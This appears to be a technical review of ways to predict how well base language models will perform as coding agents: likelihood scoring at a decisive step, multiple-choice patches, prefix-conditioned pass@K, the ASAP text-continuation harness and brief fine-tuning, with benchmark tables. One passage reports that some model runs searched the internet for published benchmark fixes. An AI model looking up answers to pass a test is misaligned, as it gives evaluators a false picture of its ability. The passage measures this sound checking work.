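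Further post-training can change the ranking of models that an early test is supposed to predict. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is 1.6 points behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the table, but *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that new fine-tuning lifted Flash above the larger model on independent tests.

### Which parts of the method matter

Yu and colleagues tested the main design choices separately. For likelihood, scoring only the decisive step instead of every step raises the correlation from 0.915 to 0.964. This change puts two pairs of models in the right order, DeepSeek-V4-Flash above Nemotron-Ultra and Kimi-K2 above Qwen. But Kimi-K2's later score is only 2.1 points above Qwen's, and the Pearson correlation hardly changes, from 0.960 to 0.965. The evidence for scoring only one step is therefore modest, and a developer who has successful runs but cannot replay the tests could get most of the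 benefit by scoring every step.

How the answers are read matters much more for Patch MCQ. With DeepSWE questions, scoring each option separately gives a correlation of 0.665, compared with 0.867 when the model sees all four options together and can reason first. Most of the gain comes from showing the options together, which gives 0.806 even without reasoning. A model that sees all the options can notice, for example, that two edits differ only in where they strip the text. When it scores them separately, much of each score comes from code and explanation unrelated to that difference.

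For pass@K, more attempts improve the correlation only until the tasks become too easy. On DeepSWE prefixes, the correlation is 0.915 at K = 8, 0.952 at K = 16 and 0.951 at K = 32. On SWE-bench Verified prefixes, it is 0.988 at both 8 and 16 but falls to 0.906 at 32, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-Ultra have each solved 82 of 98 tasks. Pass@K gives a model that solves a task once in 32 attempts the same score as one that solves it every time.

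All these comparisons use the same ten models as the main results, so the best settings may look better here than they would on other models.

### Likelihood without the decisive step

Developers used likelihood to compare models long before they trained them as agents. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives the whole text, so lower bits per byte also means better compression. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang and colleagues, 2024), which Yu and colleagues cite, found a nearly linear relation between benchmark performance and bits per character on text from a given field.

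Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, used likelihood on its own code to help choose Kimi K2.5 as a base model. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it considered each model's perplexity (2 raised to the average number of bits per token) on Cursor's internal codebase, tests of coding knowledge and state tracking, and how efficiently the model would run. Private code is useful for this test because other companies are unlikely to have trained on it.

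Cursor also tested whether lower loss leads to a better agent. It continued pretraining a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with three different amounts of compute. It then trained each checkpoint with SFT on a small dataset, followed by an identical run of reinforcement learning. Lower loss after SFT predicted higher reward after a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps.

This comparison is cleaner than one between different companies' models because the later training was the same. But the three checkpoints differ in how long they trained on Cursor's data, so any measure that improves steadily with more of that training would also have predicted the reward. Rush concludes in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's own summary, that reducing pretraining loss improves later reinforcement learning. The experiment supports this for further training of one model, but it doesn't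 show that the lowest loss identifies the best base model among those from different companies, which was the choice Cursor faced when it picked Kimi K2.5.

DeepSeek makes a similar comparison in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It calculated bits per byte for three of its own base models on internal documentation, private code repositories and academic material collected from its daily work. Qin and colleagues cite this work as an example of likelihood on agent trajectories, though the text DeepSeek describes is of a different kind. The new V4.1-Flash had the lowest score on every set, below V4-Pro, which has about three times as many parameters. DeepSeek concludes that V4.1-Flash has greater potential as a base model.

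Results on conventional tests were more mixed. V4.1-Flash scores higher than V4-Pro on HumanEval (79.4 to 76.8) but lower on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge (42.3 to 55.2). The likelihood result may partly reflect the recent code and libraries that DeepSeek added to V4.1-Flash's training data. A model trained on these will predict recent internal code better even if it is no better at solving problems. DeepSeek's comparison also omits the post-trained models' agent scores, so it cannot show how well bits per byte on these texts predicts them.

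Agent trajectories carry a similar risk. A base model trained on many runs by Kimi K3 would probably find another Kimi K3 run easier to predict, including its typical way of explaining an edit. *IQuest-Q1* tracks bits per byte on held-out trajectories, so it has the same problem if those trajectories resemble the training data. Scoring only the decisive step doesn't remove the problem, because a particular agent also wrote the golden action. Prefix-conditioned pass@K is less affected, since a fix in any style gets full credit if the tests pass.

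### The work before the decisive step

By the decisive step, another model has already found the relevant files, reproduced the bug and perhaps tried a fix that failed. In the parse_port run, the prefix includes the whole function and evidence that removing spaces from the left was not enough, so the base model only has to replace `lstrip` with `strip`. In a large repository, finding the function could be much harder than changing it, but even a base model that could never find it would be given the same prefix.

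The base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved no SWE-bench Verified tasks from a cold start, but it solved 68.4% within eight attempts when given prefixes from that benchmark. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the cold start allowed one attempt per task and used a different selection of tasks. Still, the model can clearly complete many repairs that it cannot carry out from the beginning. The selection of tasks also makes success more likely, because every prefix comes from a run that a strong agent completed. Yu and colleagues drop prefixes that are too long for a model, which removes some of the tasks that needed the most exploration.

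The argument for these measures is that they are meant to rank base models before post-training, and every model gets the same prefixes. Five of the six models in the cold-start test scored zero, but post-training largely fixed whatever had stopped them, and they became capable agents. If post-training can teach any reasonable base model to search a repository and use a harness, the quality of the base model's edits may be the better guide to how capable the final agent will be. The high correlations fit this argument, but they would also arise if models that edit well tend to explore well too.

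In that case, the measures could fail when a developer changes only one of the two abilities. For example, a new training dataset might teach a model to find relevant files and to stop searching once it has enough information. The model's scores at the decisive step might not change, because the prefix already contains the completed search, and the developer could discard a useful dataset.

More generally, Qin and colleagues object that scores on recorded runs don't show whether a model explores or tests its ideas. Prefix-conditioned pass@K only partly addresses this objection, since the model acts and reads real results for just three steps. When they let base models work on whole tasks after a short introduction, MiMo-V2.5 often kept exploring and never made an effective edit. A test that starts at the decisive step would signal to such a model that the investigation was over and begin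 the edit for it.

A developer could use existing runs to measure how much this matters. They could start the same base models at several points, such as after the first search, before the first edit and at the decisive step, and compare the resulting rankings with later agent scores. In the parse_port run, a model started before step 4 would have to work out the fix itself, without a failed attempt to learn from. Earlier starting points would need a limit of more than three steps, and more scores would probably be zero.

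## Running a base model end to end as text continuation

The idea of letting a base model work through a whole task, rather than just its last few steps, dates from 2022. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran PaLM-540B, Google's pretrained model with 540 billion parameters, as an agent without changing its weights. The prompt contained one to six solved examples that people had written as logs of thoughts, actions and observations. For a new task, the model continued a log in this format while a harness carried out its actions.

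This worked well on some tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about household jobs, PaLM completed 71% of 134 new games with the best of six prompts, and 57% on average. An earlier agent, trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of job, had reached 37%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, PaLM bought a product that met every requirement 40% of the time, compared with 28.7% for an agent trained by imitation and reinforcement learning. But on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia pages, PaLM did slightly worse with a search tool (27.4% correct) than when it answered from memory (28.7%).

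Yao and colleagues also tried a version of GPT-3, which did better than PaLM on ALFWorld (78.4% to 70.9%). This version had been trained to follow instructions, which they suggest may explain its higher score, so only the PaLM results are evidence about base models.

Two problems from this work also appear in later tests. The model sometimes repeated its last thoughts and actions and couldn't break out of the loop, and harder tasks can require more examples than fit in the prompt.

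*APTBench* ruled out running base models end to end, but eight of its nine authors later published a method for doing so, called ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation).

### A log for the model to continue

Qin and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat base models as "continuation models rather than incomplete chat models". ASAP changes only the text that passes between the model and the harness, not the weights, tasks or tests. The model gets a log format that suits it, an opening taken from another agent's run, and a hint if it gets stuck in one of two ways.

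In this format, the parse_port task might begin like this:

```
Issue: parse_port("8080 ") raises ValueError.

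## Thinking
I'll look at the layout of the repository first.

<bash>
ls
</bash>

<observation>
README.md  net  tests
</observation>

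## Thinking
The function is probably in net.

<bash>
grep -rn "def parse_port" net
</bash>

<observation>
net/config.py:12:def parse_port(text):
</observation>

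## Thinking
I'll read it.

<bash>
sed -n '12,15p' net/config.py
</bash>

<observation>
def parse_port(text):
    if not text.isdigit():
        raise ValueError("not a port: " + repr(text))
    return int(text)
</observation>

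## Thinking
```

A post-trained agent wrote these three steps. The base model takes over after the last heading, and a good continuation would be:

```
isdigit() rejects the trailing space, so strip the text before the check.

<bash>
sed -i '13i\    text = text.strip()' net/config.py
</bash>
```

The harness stops the model at `</bash>`, runs the command, adds the real output between observation tags and writes the next "Thinking" heading. This prevents the model from inventing the command's output, which base models often did in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. A run ends when the model writes `<submit/>`, reaches 30 steps or keeps repeating itself.

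Markdown headings, tags and shell logs are all common in pretraining text. The heading lets the model reason in ordinary prose, and the tags mark exactly where a command begins and ends. Pure JSON is harder to write. To edit the error message in parse_port, for example, the model would have to put a backslash before every quotation mark in the code.

Qin and colleagues took the opening steps from runs by Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7, choosing one run at random for each task. Every base model gets the same three steps. They work like a few-shot prompt, but show the start of the task itself instead of a complete solution to another task. The researchers checked that the steps neither reveal the solution nor contain part of the reference patch.

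The hints deal with two habits that ended many runs early. If a model submits before changing any source file, the harness rejects the submission and adds a line saying to edit at least one file first. A second empty submission ends the run. If the model repeats an action without progress, the harness drops the repeat and suggests a different approach, then ends the run if the model does this again. The harness never writes a command or an edit for the model.

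### Results on six base models

Qin and colleagues adapted four harnesses and ran six base models eight times on every task. The table gives percentages, except in the column that counts how many of the 500 tasks a model solved in all eight runs. The first three results columns are for SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent.

| Base model | pass@1 | pass@8 | Solved in all eight | pass@1, OpenHands | pass@1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | pass@1, BrowseComp-Plus |
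|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70 | 59.40 | 82 | 37.52 | 25.84 | 29.44 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 56.20 | 67 | 39.23 | 26.69 | 26.31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 46.60 | 16 | 32.95 | 19.80 | 20.53 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97 | 41.40 | 4 | 19.73 | 16.01 | 23.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 24.20 | 0 | 4.00 | 13.76 | 17.36 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12 | 23.00 | 0 | 4.67 | 12.50 | 14.64 |

No model scores zero, and the scores are far enough apart to rank most of the models. Size explains little of the order. Qwen3.5-9B has about a fortieth of GLM-4.5's parameters but beats it in three of the four settings. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is similar in size to Qwen3-30B-A3B but one generation newer, and it solves more than four times as many tasks with SWE-agent. The scores can't show whether the newer models are better at programming or were simply trained on more agent logs.

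MiMo-V2.5 solved 297 of the 500 tasks at least once in eight runs, a pass@8 of 59.40%, but it solved only 82 in all eight. Requiring eight successes is a strict measure of reliability, since a model that solves a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance of solving it eight times in a row, and one that solves it 50% of the time has only a 0.4% chance. If MiMo had the same 37.7% chance on every task, it would be unlikely to solve even one of the 500 in all eight runs. It solved 82 because its successes are concentrated on tasks it handles reliably.

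Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 121 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but none in all eight. By the coverage principle, even these occasional successes are encouraging for later training. Pass@1 and the all-eight count are more useful for predicting how the model would behave in a single attempt.

The ranking depends somewhat on the harness. The top two models swap places between SWE-agent and OpenHands, as do the bottom two, giving a rank correlation of 0.89. Individual scores change more. With OpenHands, Qwen3.5-9B gains 11 points and the number of tasks it solves in all eight runs rises from 16 to 51, while Qwen3-30B-A3B loses almost half its score. Qin and colleagues conclude that the test shows broad tiers of ability, and that exact ranks depend on the setting. A developer comparing two close candidates with one harness could easily pick the one that happens to suit that harness.

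The tiers carry over to other kinds of work. The rankings on Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp-Plus each differ from the SWE-agent ranking by one swap of adjacent models, a rank correlation of 0.94. The BrowseComp-Plus result is more interesting because *APTBench* had tested research only with static questions. The strongest model scores twice as high as the weakest on BrowseComp-Plus, and five times as high on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent. Weaker models may fall less far behind on BrowseComp-Plus because a search agent only has to write short queries and a short answer, and doesn't edit files.

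### How much the format and the prefix matter

To test their design, Qin and colleagues ran two of the models with SWE-agent on 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks, three times each. They used a three-step prefix in all the format tests and the combined Markdown and XML format in all the prefix tests. The table shows pass@1 in per cent.

| Setting | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
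| JSON | 4.33 | 14.67 |
| Markdown | 21.67 | 30.67 |
| XML | 27.00 | 38.00 |
| Markdown and XML, three-step prefix | 33.00 | 42.00 |
| Markdown and XML, one-step prefix | 27.67 | 32.00 |
| Markdown and XML, no prefix | 24.00 | 28.00 |

Changing the format from JSON to Markdown and XML adds 29 points for Qwen and 27 for MiMo, far more than the prefix does. An unsuitable format also distorts the comparison between the models. MiMo scores more than three times as high as Qwen in JSON, but only about a quarter higher in the combined format.

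The prefix adds 9 points for Qwen and 14 for MiMo. MiMo leads at every prefix length, and Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that the prefix mainly brings out ability without changing how models compare. The evidence comes from only one pair of models, and the gap grows from 4 points without a prefix to 9 with a three-step prefix. A score on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 3 or 4 points, so the test without a prefix hardly shows which model is better.

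A prefix can help the model by showing it how the log works and by doing part of the task. In the parse_port example, the prefix already contains the steps that find and print the function, so the base model only has to write the fix. In a large repository, three steps may achieve much less, perhaps a list of folders and a look at one file. Qin and colleagues accept that the prefix may point to relevant files, but they stopped at three steps because some longer prefixes began to reveal parts of the reference patch.

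The gains from each step suggest that the opening helps partly by showing the model some of the repository, as well as the format. A single step already shows the full format of heading, thought, command and output. Yet 10 of MiMo's 14 points come from the second and third steps. Those steps may make the pattern easier to continue, but they also show more of the repository. MiMo often explores for too long, so an opening that does some of the exploring could help it more than it helps Qwen.

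*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's success on tasks such as ALFWorld came mainly from the close similarity between the examples and the new task. Even trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, hurt performance. This is another reason for caution when a base model continues an opening from the same task, because no example could be more similar to the task.

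To test whether the choice of opening matters, Qin and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, produce a second set of openings for the same 100 tasks. Pass@1 rose by 1 point for Qwen and 2.33 for MiMo, while pass@3 fell by 2 and 3 points respectively, and MiMo stayed ahead. A developer can therefore replace one capable agent's openings with another's without much effect on the score. But both sets come from capable agents working on the same tasks, so they probably give similar guidance. A three-step opening from a different repository would show the model the format without doing any of the task. Comparing scores from the two kinds of opening would show how much of the gain comes from guidance.

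### Does a zero show a lack of ability?

These results help explain why Yu and colleagues got zeros from five of the six base models they started cold. The only model both teams ran, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 20.2% in the cold start and 24% in ASAP without a prefix. The two results agree about as closely as one could expect, given the different task sets and harnesses and the uncertainty on 100 tasks.

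The disagreement is therefore about the other ten of the eleven models in the two studies, each of which has been through only one of the two procedures. Qin and colleagues did not run the two DeepSeek-V4 models or the three Nemotron models, which scored the zeros. Yu and colleagues did not cold-start MiMo-V2.5, GLM-4.5, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3-30B-A3B or Gemma 4, though they did use Gemma 4 in their tests at the decisive step.

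The zeros are too consistent to be bad luck. A model with even a 1% chance of solving each task would have less than a 1% chance of failing all 500. Something about the model, the interface or the combination of the two must have kept almost every run from succeeding.

Several results suggest that the interface caused the zero scores. Pure JSON reduces Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score almost to zero, and a model less familiar with agent text might score zero. The five models that scored zero could also write working fixes when started at the decisive step. Even Nemotron-Nano, the weakest of them, solved 18% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks from there within eight attempts, which rules out a general inability to repair code.

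Unfamiliarity with agent logs is a plausible cause, at least for the Nemotron models. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, NVIDIA's pretraining corpus for them contains almost no agent interactions. Before training on any agent trajectories, Tencent's own 30-billion-parameter model solved 10.15% of SWE-bench Verified with the extra help of ASAP's format and prefix. The Nemotron models might also score above zero with that help, though nobody has published that test.

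An interface can hide what a model could learn to do, as it did in the ReAct experiments. With prompting alone, ReAct did worst of four methods on HotpotQA for the smaller PaLM models (8B and 62B parameters). After fine-tuning on just 3,000 successful runs, it did best of the four, and the 8B model fine-tuned with ReAct beat the 62B model prompted with any of them. Yao and colleagues attribute the poor prompted results to how hard it is to learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples.

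The interface may not fully explain the failures. Yu and colleagues' tests at the decisive step on SWE-bench Verified had models write shell commands in a fenced block, which is close to the Markdown format in which Qwen scored 21.67%. If the cold start used the same arrangement, the DeepSeek and Nemotron models failed in a format that another base model could handle. Their failures would then reflect a lack of the familiarity with agent work that post-training evidently supplied.

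Running the five models in ASAP with and without a prefix would do much to settle the question. If they solve tasks without a prefix, the format was the obstacle. If they solve tasks only with one, they need either a demonstration or help with exploration, and using openings from unrelated tasks as prefixes could show which. Until then, a score of zero shows only that a particular model failed in a particular harness.

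### Nine checkpoints of one model

Comparing models from different companies does not show what their training contributed. Qin and colleagues also ran ASAP on nine checkpoints of their own model, whose training data they know. They used SWE-agent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with eight runs per task.

| Stage | Context length | Training data | pass@1 at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8K | General text | – |
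| 2 | 8K | Higher-quality mix with question-answering and instruction data | 10.15 |
| 3 | 32K | Agent trajectories added | 27.30 |
| 4 | 128K | Agent trajectories continued | 29.95 |
| 5 | 256K | Agent trajectories continued | 30.65 |

The model could already solve a few tasks after general pretraining. Pass@1 rose most in stage 3. Two thirds of the way through that stage, it had reached 22.95%, so about three quarters of the gain had occurred by then.

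Over stage 3, the share of runs that ended with a patch the harness could apply rose from 36.33% to 63.88%, and the share of those patches that solved the task rose from about 28% to 43%. Without the higher solve rate, the score would have reached about 18% instead of 27.30%. The model also got stuck in repeated commands much less often. The jump in score did not come from learning the format, since 97% of the model's tool calls were already valid by the end of stage 2.

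The gain may not come from the trajectories, because the model's context length also grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens in the same stage. An agent's log soon exceeds 8,000 tokens. ASAP allows a single command's output to run to 100,000 characters, or very roughly 25,000 tokens, about three times the context length the stage 2 model had trained on. To run that model on longer logs, Qin and colleagues used YaRN, which extends a model's context beyond its training length. A model that handles the extended context poorly might lose track of the issue or the files it has already opened, and would then produce fewer and worse patches even if it had learned how an agent should work.

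Either change could produce the same rise, and every checkpoint before stage 3 lacks both while every later one has both. Separating their effects would take two more training runs from the end of stage 2, one with trajectories at 8K and one with long documents but no trajectories at 32K. The later stages don't help much to separate them, because the gain of only 3.35 points from 32K to 256K is compatible with a large benefit from the first extension.

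NVIDIA's researchers came closer to separating the effect of agent trajectories from that of long context and ordinary software data. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, they trained a Nemotron checkpoint with an 8K context for another 100 billion tokens at 256K, once with agent trajectories in the mix and once without, and then gave both versions the same SFT. The original checkpoint scored 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified after this SFT. The further training raised the score to 60.5% without trajectories and 63.5% with them.

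This suggests that the trajectories are the more important cause, but it is only indirect evidence about Tencent's model. Both versions went through 100 billion tokens of agent-focused SFT before the test, which could have taught them much of what they had missed. If a base model were tested directly, the effect might be larger, and the relative importance of the two causes might be different.

Differences of about a point between checkpoints also need care. Based on how much scores vary from run to run for models of similar strength in the main results, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.65 points, even when both attempt the same tasks. The rise of 4.35 points in the last third of stage 3 is well beyond this, but the differences of 1.10 points in the last third of stage 4 and 0.70 points from stage 4 to stage 5 could easily be partly chance.

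Even this precision requires 4,000 runs of up to 30 steps for each checkpoint, or as many as 120,000 calls to the model. The three-step test by Yu and colleagues, with 32 attempts on each of 120 tasks, needs at most 11,520 calls. A developer who tests every checkpoint will probably use fewer tasks or runs, and then only large changes such as the one in stage 3 will be detectable.

### What complete runs show

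Complete runs can show why a model got its score, which a multiple-choice result can't. Qin and colleagues found that MiMo and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed differently on the 100 tasks. MiMo left no patch in 33.7% of its runs, often because it kept exploring, compared with 24.3% for Qwen. When MiMo did write a patch, it solved the task 63.3% of the time, compared with 43.6% for Qwen. Qwen's failed patches were larger, broke existing behaviour more often, and sometimes didn't touch the relevant code.

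Qin and colleagues therefore suggest training Qwen on examples of small, correct patches and MiMo on runs that move promptly from exploring to a first edit. The diagnosis is plausible, but MiMo's higher success rate per patch may partly reflect which tasks it patches. If it writes patches mainly for the easier tasks and never reaches an edit on the rest, its patches will succeed more often than Qwen's even if it is no better at repair. Comparing patches only on tasks where both models wrote one would reduce this problem.

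### Hints, unfinished runs and outside help

The hints make the scores harder to interpret, because telling a model that it hasn't edited anything gives it information a good agent should keep track of on its own. Qin and colleagues point out that each kind of failure triggers at most one hint, that every model gets the same treatment, and that the model still has to produce the fix. They do not report scores with the hints switched off, so the size of the effect is unknown.

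One of their results suggests it may not be small. At the end of stage 3, 63.88% of runs by Tencent's model produced an applicable patch, but only 42.86% counted as including an "autonomous" source edit. Qin and colleagues don't define the term precisely. In some of the remaining runs, the model may have edited the source only after a hint. In others, it may have added a new file, such as a test script, without changing the source. The logs record every hint, so a developer could report the score separately for runs without hints.

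Qwen3.5-35B-A3B explicitly submitted its work in only 20.57% of runs but solved 34.23% of tasks per run, so ASAP must also be giving credit for fixes left in the files when a run ends some other way. A model that adds `.strip()` to parse_port and then rereads the file until step 30 has still fixed the bug. This rule suits a test of base models, because post-training can teach a model when to submit. But at least about 40% of Qwen's successes come from runs that a person or a program would need to stop.

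A model could also get help by looking up the published fix on the internet. Qin and colleagues searched the commands in all 24,000 runs by the six models on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent. Only 144 runs tried to use the network, and 17 of these appeared to be looking for the solution. Even if every such attempt had succeeded, no model's score would have risen by more than 0.23 points. The search can't detect a model that remembers a fix from pretraining, which is possible because the issues and their patches are public. Tasks written after a model's training data were collected would reduce that risk, and ASAP could run them without changes to its method.

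## Fine-tuning briefly before testing

ASAP adapts the harness to the base model. A developer can instead train every candidate model on the same small set of examples so that it works with the harness, and then run the ordinary benchmark.

The argument for fine-tuning briefly is that it lets developers test more directly how good an agent the model will become. Other early tests use proxies, such as the probability the model assigns to a recorded edit, whereas a fine-tuned model attempts whole tasks in the harness that the finished agent will use. The training also removes most of the formatting failures that can hide a base model's ability. All candidates get the same training, so differences between them can't come from different companies' post-training, as they can in published scores. Researchers also need such experiments to check any other early test, so a developer who has the resources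 to run them may as well use them directly.

Qin and colleagues object that fine-tuning every checkpoint takes extra compute and changes the model being evaluated. The amount of compute depends on what counts as brief. In NVIDIA's mid-training study, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, the "short" SFT uses 33 billion tokens, about twenty times as many as the whole post-training of OLMo 2 32B. Repeating it for nine checkpoints, the number Qin and colleagues tested, would take 297 billion tokens, more than the 280 billion in the longest mid-training run for the larger model in NVIDIA's study.

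How much the second objection matters depends on the developer's purpose. Suppose one of two base models never learned to search a repository during pretraining, and the fine-tuning examples teach it how. The gap between the models then shrinks or disappears. This may help a developer who is choosing a checkpoint, because full post-training would probably have closed the same gap. But a developer who wants to know what a pretraining dataset taught the model can no longer see the gap.

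The candidates' ranking may also depend on the fine-tuning recipe. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on three datasets, the same model scored higher each time, but its lead ranged from 4.5 to 14.3 points. If the candidates were closer, changing the dataset could reverse their ranking.

### Two checks with identical training

Qin and colleagues trained four base models on the same 70,000 examples and ran them with SWE-agent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table compares the trained models' pass@1 (%) with the untrained models' scores in ASAP.

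| Base model | Untrained, in ASAP | After SFT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 37.47 | 3.24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 24.60 | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 19.60 | 12.22 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12 | 18.70 | 11.58 |

The models rank in the same order before and after training, but some gained much more than others. Training cut the gap between Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-30B-A3B from 14.5 points to 5. The two weaker models may have gained more because they had more of the agent's routine left to learn.

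The small gains for the highest-scoring models probably understate the effect of training. The untrained models were given ASAP's three opening steps and its hints, whereas the fine-tuned ones presumably started from the issue alone. Without the opening steps, the untrained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved only 24% of 100 sampled tasks.

Yu and colleagues trained three base models for 1,000 steps on 16.8 billion tokens of NVIDIA's internal data. On SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron-Nano then scored 28.5%, Nemotron-Super 53.1% and Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B 61.2%. The companies' own post-trained versions rank in the same order and score 7 to 10 points higher.

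Yu and colleagues compare a small shared fine-tuning recipe with full post-training, so their result is evidence about brief fine-tuning itself. Qin and colleagues instead test whether ASAP predicts the score after fine-tuning.

Yu and colleagues also compared their three measures at the decisive step with the scores after SFT. With prefixes from SWE-bench Pro, all three measures ranked the models correctly. With prefixes from DeepSWE, only prefix-conditioned pass@32 did. Decisive-Action BPB and Patch MCQ each had a rank correlation of 0.50, which sounds like a serious failure but comes from a single swap. For n models without ties,

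ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two neighbours among three models change places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Patch MCQ, for example, put Nemotron-Super above Qwen.

A perfect score means almost as little. Three models can come in six orders, so a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of being right and scores 0.5 or better half the time. Nemotron-Nano is so far behind the other two that almost any sensible test would put it last. The only informative comparison is therefore between Nemotron-Super and Qwen, which a random guess would get right half the time.

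Qin and colleagues' result is weaker than the 24 possible orders of four models suggest, because two of the models are practically tied. Gemma and Qwen3-30B-A3B differ by 0.26 points before training and 0.9 after it, and when each model gets three attempts at every task, they are one task apart out of 500. If either order of these two counts as correct, a random ranking has a one in twelve chance of being right. Both teams are cautious about their results. Yu and colleagues see a continuing trend, not a precise estimate, and Qin and colleagues call theirs a consistency check.

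### The same base model under different recipes

Both checks included Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose scores depended heavily on the fine-tuning recipe and test setup. It scored 37.47% after Qin and colleagues' fine-tuning and 61.2% after Yu and colleagues'. Its official post-trained version scored 49.40% when Qin and colleagues ran it in SWE-agent, about 20 points below the published 69.2%. Scores after brief fine-tuning are therefore only useful for comparing models that had the same training and ran in the same harness.

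A shared recipe would be most useful for cases like MiMo-V2.5. The base models of MiMo and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B score 3.5 points apart in ASAP. When Qin and colleagues ran the official post-trained versions in SWE-agent, the gap was 24.6 points (74.00% for MiMo and 49.40% for Qwen). MiMo's base model may have had much more potential than ASAP showed, or Xiaomi may have post-trained it better for SWE-agent. Training both base models on the same data would help show which explanation is right, but Qin and colleagues left MiMo out of their fine-tuning check.

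### NVIDIA's mid-training study

NVIDIA's researchers used brief fine-tuning to develop a mid-training recipe. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* applies the recipe to Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with 30 billion parameters, and Nemotron 3.5 Super, with 120 billion. Both are newer than the Nemotron models in Yu and colleagues' tests. Mid-training uses a context of 256,000 tokens, long enough for whole repositories, and this mix of data:

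| Source | Share of tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Issues and pull requests | 40.8% | A repository's code and discussion, followed by the change its developers accepted |
| Repositories | 20.0% | Whole repositories, with files that use each other placed close together |
| Earlier pretraining data | 20.0% | Data from the last phase of pretraining, to preserve general abilities |
| Agent trajectories | 10.0% | Runs recorded in more than ten harnesses |
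| Long-context data | 5.0% | Further long texts |
| Code changes | 3.0% | Files before and after one or more edits |
| Build and system logs | 1.2% | Output of the kind that agents have to read |

The model learns to predict only the agent's turns in the trajectories. When the researchers also trained Lightning to predict the tools' replies, its SWE-bench Verified score after SFT fell from 37.8% to 27.5%. They suggest that long, noisy output such as test logs takes capacity away from learning the agent's actions.

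This experiment used an earlier version of the team's SFT. With the later version, apparently the same mid-training setup led to scores of 57.9% after short SFT and 63.5% after full SFT. Improving the SFT therefore seems to have mattered much more than any mid-training choice in the study.

To evaluate the mid-training, the researchers gave each mid-trained model and its starting checkpoint the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT data contain about 430,000 trajectories, most of them generated by GLM-5.2, and cover software engineering, command-line work, search, conversations that involve tool use, and office-type knowledge work. Short SFT uses 33 billion tokens, and full SFT uses 100 billion.

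Lightning improved on all four benchmarks. After 500 billion tokens of mid-training and full SFT, it scored 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 60.7% without mid-training. Its score rose from 55.8% to 62.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, from 32.0% to 35.5% on SWE-bench Pro, and from 22.6% to 23.6% on Terminal-Bench. The share of SWE-bench Pro runs that failed because they filled the context window also fell from 4.1% to 0.6%.

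The results for Super are more mixed. The table shows pass@1 in per cent, with and without 280 billion tokens of mid-training.

| Benchmark | Short SFT, without | Short SFT, with | Full SFT, without | Full SFT, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 6.4 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 15.7 |
| BrowseComp (subset) | 64.2 | 67.2 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.3 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 74.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.9 | 67.4 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
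| SWE-bench Pro | 52.1 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 51.8 |

On DeepSWE, the hardest of these benchmarks, the mid-trained model did slightly better after short SFT than the original did after full SFT. A test after short SFT partly measures how much of the agent's work a model has already learned, and longer training can reduce the mid-trained model's lead, which fell here from 6 points to 4. On BrowseComp, the lead was 3 points after both amounts of SFT. This result is one of the few measurements of how changing a base model affects a search agent.

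### Does a short run predict a longer one?

The researchers conclude that gains after short SFT carry over to full SFT, so the short version can serve as a quick check. Their tables support this only for large differences. In sixteen cases, the tables compare a mid-trained model with its starting checkpoint after both short and full SFT. The difference changes sign between short and full SFT in six of these cases, including two in the table above, and shrinks to zero in a seventh. All four differences of at least 3 points after short SFT keep their sign. The largest difference that reverses is on Terminal-Bench, where mid-trained Lightning is 2 points behind after short SFT and 2.2 points ahead after full SFT.

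The short and full runs draw on the same data, so these reversals can occur without a change of dataset. Many of them are probably noise. The researchers report that Super's DeepSWE score shifts by about 2 points when they repeat a run, and its scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro by about 1 point. Every comparison also rests on a single training run. A developer can use a short run to find a change worth several points, but would need repeated runs to choose between recipes one or two points apart.

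Testing after short SFT can also miss a useful change. In an early experiment with 100 billion tokens of mid-training, Lightning's gain on SWE-bench Verified was 0.8 points after short SFT and 3.8 after full SFT. A developer who saw only the short-SFT result on that benchmark might have dropped the recipe. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain was larger after short SFT, at 8.2 points compared with 3.7 after full SFT.

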